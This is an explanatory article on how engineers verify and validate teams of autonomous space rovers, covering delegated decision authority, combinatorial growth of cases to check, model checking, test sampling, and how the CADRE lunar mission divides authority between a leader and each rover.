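# Verifying and Validating Robot Teams That Make Their Own Local Decisions

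## What must be checked when a robot team makes its own decisions

A robot team is a group of robots that work toward one goal, such as mapping a patch of the Moon or searching a flooded mine. A mission planner sets the goal and divides the work. The planner can be a person, a program, or people working with a program, and the program can run on Earth or on one of the robots. The planner gives each robot a role, which defines the tasks it must do, the resources it may use for them (time, battery charge and radio use) and the limits it must stay within. Within its role, a robot may have some local decision authority, meaning it can make certain choices without approval from the planner or a human operator. This authority may cover only steering around a rock, or it may extend to abandoning a task.

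*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated robot in an assembly plant may run without help, but its owners control what it will meet and can therefore predict its decisions. An autonomous robot works in places its owners cannot predict. They give it a goal and the authority to decide how to achieve it.

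Someone, such as a flight director, a safety board or the client who owns the robots, has to approve a mission before the team sets out. The approver can read any orders the robots will follow, but can't review the actions the robots will choose for themselves, because those haven't been decided yet.

### From command sequences to goals

Operators still command most spacecraft with sequences, which are lists of commands written on the ground. Each command runs at a set clock time or a set interval after the previous command. Troesch, Mirza and colleagues (2020) point out in *MEXEC* that a sequence holds no record of why a command is there. For example, a sequence might turn on a camera heater at 10:00 and take a picture at 10:20. Nothing on board connects the two commands, so if the heater fails, the camera still takes its picture cold. Some sequences contain "if" statements or responses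 to particular events, but their flexibility is limited. When something unexpected happens, the spacecraft often enters safe mode, a protective state in which it suspends its planned work, even when it could have safely carried out some of the remaining tasks.

Even a fixed sequence of activities can vary in timing. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team behind NASA's Curiosity rover grouped each Martian day's activities into blocks. Driving takes longer on some ground, and taking pictures takes longer in some light, so the planners added spare time to every block. A cleanup step after each block ended anything still running before the next one began. The people who checked such a plan had to allow for a range of timings, but they knew more or less which activities would take place and in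 what order.

With goal-based commanding, operators send an aim such as "explore this region" and software turns it into actions. One example is MEXEC, planning software that Troesch and colleagues built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Each task in MEXEC includes a command, the conditions that must hold before and during the task, and the task's expected effects, such as a drop in battery charge. The planner places tasks on a timeline so that the predicted effects of one do not break the conditions of another. Shortly before a task is due, the planner passes it to the executive, the software that starts, monitors and stops tasks. The executive checks the conditions against the spacecraft's actual state and issues the command only if they hold. If the conditions are not met within a set time, or if one stops holding during the task, the executive marks the task as failed and reports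 back to the planner. The planner can then build a new schedule from the current state, which is called replanning. In the camera example, the picture task would require the camera to be above a certain temperature, so a slow heater would delay the picture instead of spoiling it.

Between the fixed sequence and the bare goal lie intermediate arrangements. ECSS (2025), the European body that writes standards for space projects, sorts them into four levels:

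| Level | How the spacecraft carries out its mission |
|---|---|
| E1 | Controllers on the ground direct normal operations in real time |
| E2 | The spacecraft stores and runs operations that the ground planned in advance |
| E3 | On-board software adapts operations in response to events |
| E4 | On-board software works toward goals and replans the mission |

A plain command sequence belongs at E2 and "explore this region" at E4. These levels describe a whole spacecraft, but missions usually grant authority over individual functions. ECSS also requires that controllers be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately. For example, a mission can let a robot choose its own path while ground controllers make all decisions about its radio.

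Sequences work less well for teams than for single spacecraft. Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon*, which describes CADRE, a NASA mission of three cooperating lunar rovers planned for late 2026. Links between robots are slow and carry little data. One robot may be hot or low on charge when its neighbour is neither, and a robot may drop out for an hour or permanently. Anyone writing a sequence in which rover A meets rover B at noon has to guess beforehand everything that could make either rover late.

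### Why missions hand decisions over

Distance is the most obvious reason to let robots make their own decisions. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes each way, so nobody can steer a rover live. Human drivers have instead planned routes as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent them to the rover to follow.

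In practice, working hours on Earth cause more delay than the speed of light does. Curiosity's operators mostly worked during the day on Earth, and the rover's end-of-day data often arrived after they had gone home. The rover then started the next Martian day without new commands, and the team had to avoid activities, especially long drives, whose results it would need to see before planning the next step. Gaines and colleagues counted 41% of the mission's Martian days as restricted in this way. That figure dates from 2017, but better software on the ground does not remove the cause, which is the mismatch between Earth working hours and the Martian day.

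Contact can also fail completely. ECSS requires a spacecraft to continue normal operations without the ground for a period that each mission sets. For deep-space missions, this is typically ten days plus the longest conjunction, when the Sun is between the spacecraft and Earth. On the Moon, the gaps are shorter and harder to predict. Wanjiku Chebet Kanjumba, a doctoral candidate in aerospace engineering, explains in Robohub's *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* that crater rims near the lunar south pole can block a rover's line of sight to its relay satellites. A rover that descends into a shadowed crater may be out of contact for the whole trip, and while it waits for instructions it uses charge that it can't replace until it returns to sunlight.

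The number of people needed to write the plans is also a concern. A member of Curiosity's operations team wrote in NASA's *Sols 3757-3758* that building a plan takes six to seven hours on average. That is a team's effort for one rover. A survey robot with two instruments should need less planning than Curiosity, but the work still grows with each robot, and somebody must also check that the separate plans fit together.

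All of this is a reason to give robots some authority, but it doesn't determine how much. The planner may as well keep any decision that can wait until tomorrow's radio contact, since a twelve-minute delay doesn't justify handing that decision to the robots.

### Verification and validation

Engineers check any system in two ways. Verification shows that a system or plan meets its written specification. Validation shows that the system does what its users need in the conditions where it will work. NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, expresses the difference as two questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Engineers base verification tests on the approved requirements and generally run them in a controlled environment. They base validation tests on the description of how people mean to use the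 system, and these tests need real or realistically simulated conditions.

A system can pass verification and fail validation, and the robotic lunar lander HAKUTO-R is nearly a textbook case. The Japanese company ispace tried to land it on the Moon in April 2023. The lander continuously estimated its altitude and compared the estimate with readings from a laser rangefinder. To guard against a faulty sensor, its software rejected any reading too far from the estimate. On the way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres and the measured altitude jumped. The software rejected this correct reading and the ones that followed, and the lander later calculated that it had reached the surface while it was still about five kilometres up. It kept descending at roughly one metre per second until it ran out of fuel and fell to the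 surface.

ispace (2023) attributed the crash to software that "did not perform as expected", which sounds like a failure of verification. The details point the other way. The filter did what its designers had built it to do. Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, called the filter a deliberate choice, and SpaceNews reported that ispace took the blame itself, because it traced the failure to requirements it had set for the software's developer, Draper. Code can satisfy every one of those requirements and still bring down a lander over a crater rim. What had changed was the place. ispace had originally chosen a plain with few craters, and it moved the landing to Atlas Crater after the mission's critical design review in February 2021. Its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route.

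The ispace lander case is especially relevant to robot teams because they can change where they operate during a mission. ispace changed its landing site once, on the ground, years before the landing. A planner makes the same kind of change when it reassigns a rover to a new area, and so does a rover when it picks its own detour. Either change can take a robot outside the conditions in which it was validated, even if the robot still meets its full specification.

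### An invented mission: three survey rovers

A made-up example, with numbers chosen for easy calculation, illustrates the arithmetic of such missions. Three survey rovers, A, B and C, have to map a stretch of rough ground.

The mission planner gives each rover its own area, and the areas do not overlap. That area, with the measurements to take in it, a battery reserve to keep and a steepest permitted slope, makes up the rover's role. Each rover's route contains five decision points, places where it has to settle what to do about the next measurement without asking anyone. It has four choices at each:

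- **Continue:** drive to the measurement site by the planned path and take the measurement.
- **Wait:** stay put for a fixed time, for better light or more charge, and then go.
- **Reroute:** reach the same site by a different path inside the rover's own area.
- **Refuse:** leave the measurement out, report this to the planner and drive on.

Whatever a rover chooses at one decision point, it then goes to the next, so every rover that survives reaches all five. The rovers communicate with the planner through a single shared radio relay that serves one rover at a time.

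The mission's owner has set a single risk criterion, a stated limit that a plan must meet to win approval: the chance of losing any rover must be at most 3%. "Losing" means that the rover permanently stops moving or answering. In symbols,

P(at least one of A, B and C is lost during the mission) ≤ 0.03.

The limit covers the team. It does not allow each rover a 3% chance of its own.

### A plan, the software behind it, and the team

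An approver who faces this mission may have three different objects to check, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

A particular plan is the easiest to examine because it exists before the mission starts, and engineers can simulate it as often as they like. JPL did this in December 2025, when a generative AI model chose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the values a rover reports about its own state. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on one day and 246 metres two days later. The engineers only had to check the plan for these drives, not establish that the model always plans well. In the survey mission, the plan is the set of routes and times for A, B and C.

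The approver cannot check a plan this way if a robot makes it out of contact, and has to examine the software that makes or changes plans instead. Leahy and colleagues say that planners and schedulers need their own verification techniques because they combine actions during operation. They rule out exhaustive testing as the main method because the situations vary too widely. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) adds that, unless the environment is especially simple, nobody can list all the decisions a system may face and fix the correct answers beforehand. The approver therefore has to check whether the software's decisions will always follow given rules. For rover A, this includes checking whether "reroute" could ever produce a path steeper than the permitted slope, on any map the rover might build.

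A robot team can behave wrongly even when the software on each robot is sound. Rabideau and colleagues found that a joint task can have conditions that no single robot can check, because each robot's controller observes only that robot's own state. The survey rovers could have this problem even if nothing is faulty. Suppose A, B and C all choose to wait for the sun one morning, which is sensible for each of them. All three then finish their measurements in the same half hour and need the relay at once. Only two get through before the contact window closes, so the third rover's map stays on board overnight and the planner lays out the next day's routes without it.

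## Why local decisions multiply the checking

The jam at the relay came from three choices that were each sensible. An approver who checked each rover's options separately would have passed all of them. To find the jam beforehand, the approver would have to check combinations of options, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of robots or decisions. This growth has several causes, and the three-rover mission is small enough to count most of their effects exactly.

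### Choices

Rover A has four options at each of five decision points, so it has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories, where a history is a complete record of the rover's choices. A simulator that took one second per history would simulate them all in about 17 minutes.

With B and C added, the team has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of choices at each stage. Over five stages that makes 64⁵ = 1,073,741,824 histories, which the same simulator would need 34 years to run. A fourth rover would multiply the total by 1,024, to about 1.1 trillion. Even these totals undercount the cases to check, because a history records only the choices and leaves out the slope, the light and the battery charge.

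An approver needs to check all billion combined histories only if the rovers can affect one another. If they shared no ground, relay or tasks, nothing B did could make A's history unsafe, and the approver could check each rover alone, which takes 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 histories. The survey rovers have separate areas but share a relay, so those 3,072 checks would cover slopes and batteries but miss the jam. Designers who divide the decisions well can bring the workload closer to 3,072 histories than to a billion.

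### The order of events

Each rover makes its own five decisions in a fixed order, but nothing fixes how the three sequences mesh. B may be on its fourth decision when A reaches its second. Fifteen decisions have 15! possible orders, or about 1.3 trillion. Most of those are impossible, since they would have a rover making its third decision before its first. One rover's five decisions have 5! = 120 orders among themselves, of which only one can happen, so the total has to be divided by 120 once for each rover:

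15! / (5!)³ = 756,756.

Any of these orders can go with any of the billion combinations of choices, which gives an upper limit of about 813 trillion cases. Most of the orders make no difference. If A reroutes at ten o'clock and B waits at half past, the outcome is the same as if B had gone first. Order matters when the rovers need something they share, such as the relay. The first rover to call the relay gets it, and the second may then make a different choice.

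An order of events too rare to appear in tests can still occur in flight. In May 1999, NASA gave control of its Deep Space One probe to Remote Agent, an AI program that planned and ran the spacecraft's activities. Engineers had tested the program extensively for a year, but they had to stop it within hours of the handover because part of it had deadlocked, meaning that processes were waiting for one another and none could continue. *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur, 2000) attributes the deadlock to two processes running in an unlikely order that never came up during the tests. Remote Agent was running again two days later and met all its objectives.

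Pecheur used the episode in a wider argument about scenario testing, in which engineers feed a program scripted inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. This suits a conventional spacecraft, because people on the ground choose the response to each situation and the program carries it out. An autonomous program contains its own responses to every possible combination of events, and test scripts cover very few of them. Testers also find it harder to steer the program into a chosen situation, since it makes decisions on board that they used to make through the command link. Because its parts run at the same time, the same inputs can lead to different results on different runs, so passing a test doesn't guarantee success even in the tested scenario. Nineteen years later, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) surveyed the field in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous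 Robotic Systems* and still judged testing and simulation insufficient on their own.

### What each robot knows

The counts so far assume that every rover acts on correct information. In practice, A knows B's position only from B's last message. Each rover keeps a record of the other two, so the team has six records. If each record is either current or out of date, every physical situation has 2⁶ = 64 versions, and a rover may choose differently in each.

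Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, studied this problem by simulating robots that share a floor and detect obstacles by laser. Each robot stores the nearest obstacles from its latest scan, and this data goes out of date as the robot moves. They therefore required every action to last more than twice as long as the interval between the scans it relies on. Routes also go out of date, because another robot may drive onto a path moments after it was computed to be free of collisions. Laser scans arrive many times a minute, but reports between lunar rovers may be an hour apart. Taken literally, the same rule would let a rover use an hourly report only for actions that last more than two hours.

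Fresh information doesn't help with a condition that no single robot can observe. Suppose each of three survey rovers can finish its measurements in any of four half-hour slots. That makes twelve individual cases, all acceptable. But the rovers' finishing times can combine in 4³ = 64 ways, and studying the twelve cases separately won't reveal the four combinations in which all three rovers finish in the same slot and jam the relay.

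Another example comes from an experiment with a swarm, a group of simple, usually identical robots that follow the same local rules. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) examined the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep the swarm together using short-range radio. Each robot drives forward and counts the neighbours within range. If the count falls below a threshold, the robot turns round, and once it has regained contact, it turns again in a random direction.

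With the threshold at one neighbour, a group of three could lose a member. Two of the robots drove north, one directly ahead of the other, while the third drove south and lost contact. It turned round and followed them at the same speed, so it never caught up. The other two still had the one neighbour they needed, so neither reacted. Whether the group is together depends on all three robots, and no robot could check this alone. Dixon and colleagues then raised the threshold to two neighbours, but the rules still failed because all three robots could end up driving the same way for ever, each out of range of at least one other.

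### When a robot drops out

If each of three rovers is either working or lost, there are 2³ = 8 possible combinations. The planner also has to allow for a rover that works but can't get a message through, which nobody can tell from a lost one at a distance. This third condition raises the total to 3³ = 27 combinations for three rovers and to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for a team of ten.

Losing a rover also changes the work of those that remain. If A fails, the planner may give its unmapped ground to B and C, whose roles are then no longer the ones the approver checked. A can fail at any of its five decision points, and B and C may each have completed from zero to five of theirs by then, so the planner might have to start again from any of 5 × 6 × 6 = 180 situations. Including the cases where B or C fails first brings the total to 540. Each new plan has its own choices, orders and possible failures, and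 it may send a rover onto ground nobody validated it for, as happened with ispace's lander.

In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty*, Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues (2018) computed task reassignments in advance. They modelled each robot as a Markov decision process, which lists the robot's possible states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each result, including failure. They used these models to compute a first plan for the team, then identified the states in which a robot might fail under that plan and computed a new team plan from each. An approver gets a probability that the team will finish its tasks, which accounts for the reassignments.

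The method stays manageable because it assumes that no task depends on another, each task needs only one robot, the robots never get in each other's way, and communication is perfect. Separate survey areas nearly meet the first three conditions, but a lunar team can't count on perfect communication. Faruq and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the planner needs a much more demanding kind of model, one that allows for robots lacking information about each other's states.

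### Growth in swarm models

Researchers have used model checkers to measure how much computing these combinations require. A model checker is a program that searches every state a model can reach for one that violates a stated property. To check the alpha algorithm, Dixon and colleagues placed their robots on a small grid. Each robot occupies one square, faces one of four directions and is either driving normally or trying to rejoin the group. On a 5 × 5 grid, one robot has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 states, two have 200² and three have 200³.

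| Grid | Two robots, moving together | Three robots, moving together | Three robots, taking turns in a varying order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 40,000 | 8 million | 168 million |
| 6 × 6 | 82,944 | 24 million | 502 million |
| 8 × 8 | 262,144 | 134 million | 2.8 billion |

Computer scientists call this growth state-space explosion. When the robots moved together, the checks on two robots finished in under a second. With three robots, the checks took up to an hour on the 5 × 5 grid and longer on the 6 × 6 grid.

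The assumption about the order of movement changed the result as well as the amount of checking. Two robots that moved simultaneously always regained contact. When they moved one at a time, the model checker found cases in which they lost each other permanently, because a robot had to wait for its turn to react. Contrary to their expectations, Dixon and colleagues decided that simultaneous movement better matched the real robots, which check for neighbours several times during each step. Anyone who models a rover team has to make the same judgement, and a wrong one can produce a false alarm or hide a real fault.

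Those runs used a PC with 3 GB of memory. Computers have improved a great deal since, but each extra robot on the 5 × 5 grid multiplies the number of states by 200, so a machine that can handle a thousand times as many states can handle only one more robot. Later work ran into the same problem. In one setting reported in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), the search tree had 2 nodes for one robot and 18 for two. For three robots, the search passed 12,000 nodes and had found no answer after 60 seconds. A review, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), names scalability as the main challenge for robot teams and adds that guarantees become significantly harder to preserve when robots must decide with limited communication.

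Raw state counts can also overstate the work of checking. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2015) reports that three alpha-algorithm robots on an 8 × 8 grid could reach 1.1 million of 403 million states when they moved in a fixed order, and 68 million of 134 million when they moved at their own pace. Pecheur reported a model of a plant for making fuel on Mars that had about 10⁵⁰ states. A model checker finished in under a minute because it handled whole sets of states at once and no state was more than three steps from the start.

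Antuña and colleagues then reduced the number of states from 68 million to about half a million by describing every position relative to one of the robots. Situations that differed only by a shift or a rotation of the whole group now counted as one. A check on a 6 × 6 grid that had taken almost ten hours took seven minutes. This works because the robots are interchangeable and every square of the grid is like every other. Real ground varies, so a rover facing north on a slope is in a different situation from one facing north on the flat, and a change of coordinates cannot merge the two.

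For identical robots, one proof can sometimes cover every team size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, replaced the swarm with a single abstract model, potentially much smaller, whose results hold for a swarm of any size. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, in *Verification for space robotics*, describe a similar approach for rovers that vote on a proposal, such as sending one of them to help an astronaut. Each rover broadcasts 1 to accept or 0 to reject, then adopts the lowest value it has received, so a single rejection makes every rover reject. Their logic can express the claim that all the rovers reach the same decision without specifying how many there are. It also assumes that the network delivers every message, although a crater rim can block the signal.

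Without such a proof, an approver can't extend a result from a small team to a larger one. Pecheur warned that a property that holds for four components may fail for five, and the alpha algorithm passed with two robots but failed with three.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

An approver who can't check every case can sample them. Let p be the probability that the team loses a rover during a mission. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be able to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the approver needs enough trials that a team with rate p would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

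(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The survey mission's limit of 3% requires 99 trials without a loss. A limit of 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. Each trial is a run of the complete mission with all three rovers. If one trial ends in a loss, the approver needs 157 trials in total, with no further losses, to support the same claim.

Sampling is attractive because the formula does not depend on the number of possible histories, so 99 trials are enough whether the team has a thousand histories or a trillion. But the approver learns only how often the team fails, not which histories are dangerous. A fatal sequence that comes up once in 10,000 missions has about a 1% chance of appearing in 99 trials. That may be acceptable for a mission that flies once with a 3% failure limit, but it is less acceptable for a fleet that repeats the mission every day.

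The formula also requires the trials to be independent and representative of the mission. Ninety-nine runs on one simulated map, with slightly different sensor noise, are closer to one trial than to 99 independent ones. Similarly, three rovers with the same software don't provide three independent tests of it. Pecheur pointed out that hardware wears out at random, whereas programs fail almost entirely because of design errors, which every copy shares.

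Software changes also undermine the count of clean trials. If the developers rewrite how the rovers share the relay, the 99 clean trials tested a program that will not fly. The new program has its own failure rate, and its count starts at zero unless the developers can show that the change cannot affect what the trials tested. This is hard to show because even a small change can alter timing, and the Remote Agent deadlock depended on timing. For the same reason, if a trial fails and the engineers repair the cause, they can't discard the failure and keep the other 98 results.

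Moving to a new site changes the conditions that the trials were supposed to represent, even though the software stays the same. If a type of loose slope appears in 1% of test runs and wrecks a rover half the time, the loss rate in testing is 0.5%, and a team has about a 61% chance of completing 99 trials without a loss. If the mission then moves to a site where such slopes appear in 20% of runs, the loss rate rises to 10%, more than three times the limit, and the 99 clean trials would not have revealed this risk.

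*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more extreme version of this problem. The roadmap, from a workshop at the Keck Institute for Space Studies, proposes spacecraft that would adapt their own functions on worlds nobody has visited. It rules out exhaustive testing because of the cost, the schedule and the growth in combinations. It notes that engineers on earlier missions already relied on representative cases and on bounding cases, which mark the limits of what a system should have to handle. More computing power helps only so far because engineers can now run more simulations than they can review, so the roadmap suggests using AI tools to search for dangerous scenarios and sort the results.

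Ono and colleagues argue that validation matters more than verification for systems that change during a mission. Nobody can write a full specification for behaviour that will depend on what the spacecraft finds, and earlier validation may no longer describe how the system will behave later. They therefore propose that teams continue validating during the mission. That suits a slow rover but not a flyby, which has to work the first time. They compare such validation to the approval of pilots, who show that they behave acceptably within set bounds but don't have to fly through every possible situation.

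This argument comes from a planning workshop and isn't yet backed by a mission. It applies only partly to the survey rovers, because their slope limit and battery reserve are the same at every site and developers can still verify the software against both. The roadmap itself keeps requirements wherever people can state them in advance. But validation at one site can't establish whether the rovers will measure slope correctly on the ground at another.

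### Whether central control is easier to check

A planner that made every decision would remove the billion histories but add other cases to check. Each of the fifteen decisions would need a message that either arrives in time or doesn't, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns of contact. Engineers would also have to decide what a rover does when no message comes, and check that behavior. The rover cannot simply stop and wait in a shadowed crater, because waiting drains the battery. Missions run from Earth already have this problem. According to Ono and colleagues, the automatic fault responses on past planetary missions were too varied and complex to test exhaustively.

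A central planner also works from old reports. Its slope reading for B's position dates from B's last message, while B can measure the slope now. If B decides for itself, the approver no longer has to consider commands that were right an hour earlier but are wrong by the time they arrive.

Letting a robot refuse a task removes other cases that would need checking. Cardoso and colleagues built a simulated Curiosity rover with a filter between the program that chose its movements and the wheels. The filter blocked any turn at a speed above 10 and any straight drive above 15, in the simulator's units. Whoever approves this rover needs to check the filter and what the rover does after a blocked command, but not what happens in a turn at 20, because that command never reaches the wheels.

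Allowing rovers to refuse gives the survey mission's approver more histories to count but fewer that could break the 3% limit. Without refusal, each rover has three choices and the team has 3¹⁵ = 14.3 million histories. Adding refusal as a fourth choice multiplies that total by 75. If a rover that refused then stayed where it was for the rest of the mission, it would have 364 histories instead of 1,024, and the team would have about 48 million. A fixed rule reduces the checking more. A rover that must refuse whenever the measured slope exceeds the limit has no choice to make, and the developers can verify that rule by itself instead of following it through every history. Most of the histories that refusal adds are harmless, because in them a rover skips a measurement it might have tipped over trying to take.

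That advantage shrinks if another robot depends on the refused task. If B plans its route from A's map, a refusal by A changes B's mission too, and the approver has to follow both rovers together.

The same dependence determines how much checking any other delegated choice needs. Letting A pick its own way round a rock adds almost no checking, provided A stays inside its area and arrives by the plan's deadline, because B and C will do the same things whichever way it goes. Waiting is the most cautious of the four options, but it needs more checking because it changes when A will need the relay. A choice that A bases on where it believes B to be needs still more, because the approver must include the cases in which A is wrong. The planner can keep the checking for waiting small by giving each rover its own relay slot and a latest time to finish. If the rovers may wait without such a limit,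 the approver must again check all three together.

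## Dividing decisions between the planner and the robots

When the planner gives each rover a relay slot and a latest finishing time, it keeps one decision (who uses the relay when) and sets a limit on another (how long a rover may wait). An approver can then check the timetable without knowing what the rovers will do, and can check each rover without knowing what the others will do. To get the same benefit for a whole mission, someone has to write down the division of authority, decision by decision. For the survey mission, the record might look like this:

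| Decision | Made by | Limit | Information needed | If the information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which ground each rover maps | Planner | Areas never overlap | Latest map from each rover | Areas stay as they are |
| Who uses the relay, and when | Planner | One rover per slot | The timetable | The rover keeps its data until its next slot |
| Path to a measurement site | Rover | Inside its own area, below the slope limit | Its own cameras and tilt sensor | The rover stops |
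| How long to wait | Rover | Measurement finished by the set time | Its own clock and battery reading | The rover skips the measurement |
| Whether to refuse | Rover | Must refuse above the slope limit or below the battery reserve | Its own tilt and battery readings | The rover refuses |

Each decision left to a rover depends only on its own readings, so a lost message can't affect it. The planner makes the decisions that need information from several rovers. The last column needs as much checking as the others, because stopping isn't always safe.

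### Five ways to coordinate a team

How far an approver can check a team piece by piece depends on how the robots decide which of them does each task. Rabideau and colleagues list five approaches from the research literature, and each requires the approver to verify something different.

| Approach | How the team decides | What an approver must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Central planning | One planner treats the team as a single machine | The planner, the age of the reports it uses, and what each robot does when no orders arrive |
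| Elected leader | The robots choose one of themselves to plan for all | All of the above, and that the team never follows two leaders at once |
| Auction | Robots bid for tasks according to their state and resources | That each task gets exactly one winner even when messages go missing |
| Shared world model | Every robot keeps a picture of the whole team, plans for everyone and carries out its own part | That the pictures agree, or that the team stays safe when they differ |
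| Neighbour rules | Each robot follows simple rules about the robots near it | The behaviour of the whole group at every size, since there is no plan to inspect |

A shared world model suits robots with dependable radio links, such as NASA's Starling satellites in Earth orbit. CADRE's designers decided against one because obstructions and disturbed soil on the Moon can interrupt the links between rovers, and the resulting confusion would be hard to diagnose. For example, rover A's model might show rover B still charging while B's own model shows it ready to drive. Each rover would then compute a sensible plan for the whole team, but the plans would differ, and both rovers might set off for the same site.

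Auctions have a similar weakness. In *GLocal*, Frasheri, Miloradović and colleagues simulated a team that negotiates when a robot fails. The first robot to notice the failure offers each of the lost robot's tasks to the others, and the most suitable bidder takes it. If any task is left over, a central planner reassigns all the unfinished work. Missions finished sooner this way than when the central planner handled every failure. But the simulation assumed that every robot could hear every other at any distance and that no two robots would start negotiating over the same task at once. It also stopped the mission clock during negotiations. Even with these assumptions, news of a finished task could arrive late, and the team could do the task twice. An approver would have to find out how much of the time saving remains when the link is slow and unreliable.

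*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise for mixed teams of exploring robots. Mission control keeps a single list of objectives, each with a location and a type, such as "measure this rock". Each robot scores the open objectives by its own equipment, travel distance and battery charge, and skips any for which a teammate has registered a higher score. It then claims the highest-scoring one left, and starts work only if the claim succeeds. The approver need only check the list to confirm that two robots never hold the same objective. However, a robot that is out of contact can't claim its next objective.

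### How CADRE divides authority

CADRE combines an elected leader with a local controller on each machine. The team consists of three rovers and a base station, which relays messages to and from Earth and contributes computing power. It is bound for the Moon's Reiner Gamma region, where Intuitive Machines (2026) plans to land its IM-3 spacecraft. The launch has slipped into 2027, according to Foust (2026) in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, so all evidence about the design still comes from Earth.

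People on the ground set the region to explore or the point to reach, and they can exclude a rover from an experiment. A hardware timer that the autonomy software cannot control shuts the whole team down at 25 and 55 minutes past each hour. The planner must have the rovers parked before each shutdown.

Every ten seconds, an algorithm running across the team picks one member as the appointer. The appointer chooses as leader the member furthest from its temperature and power limits, but keeps the current leader if the difference is small. Another member, the "designated survivor", keeps a copy of the leader's information. The designers accepted that copies of the team's data on different machines may disagree at any given moment. Because only the leader plans, an old entry can make the plan worse but can't cause two rovers to follow conflicting plans.

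The leader reviews its schedule once a second. About five seconds before a task is due to start, it hands the task to the controller on the rover that will carry it out. Until then, the leader can move or drop the task without calling it back from a rover.

The controller, which runs on MEXEC, can delay a task or declare it failed. After a failure, it issues commands that leave the rover in a recoverable state. It has access only to its own rover's state. If the leader schedules a drive using an old battery reading, the controller checks the current reading and blocks the drive if the charge is too low. An approver can therefore check the battery and temperature limits on each controller without assessing the leader's information.

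Only the leader can check conditions that involve several rovers. It cannot hold back a task it has already handed over, so it checks shortly after the task starts whether the starting conditions were met. It checks continuing conditions for as long as the task runs. If a condition fails, the leader sends an abort message, the rover's controller stops the task, and the leader replans.

When the leader changes, a rover could keep following old orders while its teammates follow new ones. To prevent this, each controller drops the tasks it has not started, lets the running ones finish and only then acknowledges the new leader. The new leader schedules nothing until every participating controller has acknowledged it. Rabideau and colleagues give ten seconds as the maximum idle time after a leader is lost. An approver should ask for a test of that figure with a long task running, since the controller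 cannot acknowledge the new leader until the task ends. The approver should also ask for a test in which one rover never acknowledges.

### Corridors and the assume-guarantee argument

CADRE's two experiments need very different amounts of coordination. In the first, the leader divides unexplored ground into as many parts as there are rovers, and each rover explores its own part. If one can't drive, the others carry on. In the second, the rovers drive in formation while taking radar readings of the ground beneath them. Operators specify the distances between the rovers and the largest deviation that still gives usable data.

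No rover can check the whole formation alone, so the leader plans all three paths together. It gives each rover a time-stamped corridor, which is a strip of ground around the rover's path with limits on when the rover may be at each point. If every rover stays in its own corridor, the formation limit holds.

Some invented numbers show why. Let the planned distance between A and B be 5 metres at every moment, with an allowed deviation of 1 metre. Each corridor keeps its rover within half a metre of its planned position at that moment. Each rover can change the distance between them by at most half a metre, so the distance stays between 4 and 6 metres. In general, if rovers i and j stay within rᵢ and rⱼ of their planned positions, and those positions are always the required distance apart, the deviation is at most

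rᵢ + rⱼ.

The leader has to choose corridors that keep this sum within the allowed deviation for every pair. The time limits are essential because a rover could stay on the right strip of ground and still be 3 metres behind schedule.

Engineers call this an assume-guarantee argument. They write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ to mean that component C guarantees G as long as assumption A holds. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) formally defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of sets of possible behaviours. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G, so the contract doesn't restrict what the component does when the assumption fails.

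For the formation drive, the argument has three parts:

1. The leader guarantees that any positions inside the corridors satisfy the formation limit, assuming that the rovers' reported positions are correct.
2. Each rover guarantees that it will stay in its corridor or else stop and report, assuming that its clock and its estimate of its own position are accurate.
3. The radio link guarantees that a report reaches the leader, and an abort message reaches the other rovers, within a stated time.

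Together they guarantee that either the formation limit holds or every rover stops within the stated time. An approver can check each part separately. When engineers combine contracts, the team's guarantee includes all the individual guarantees. Any assumption covered by another component's guarantee drops out, and the approver must establish the remaining assumptions, which concern the outside world.

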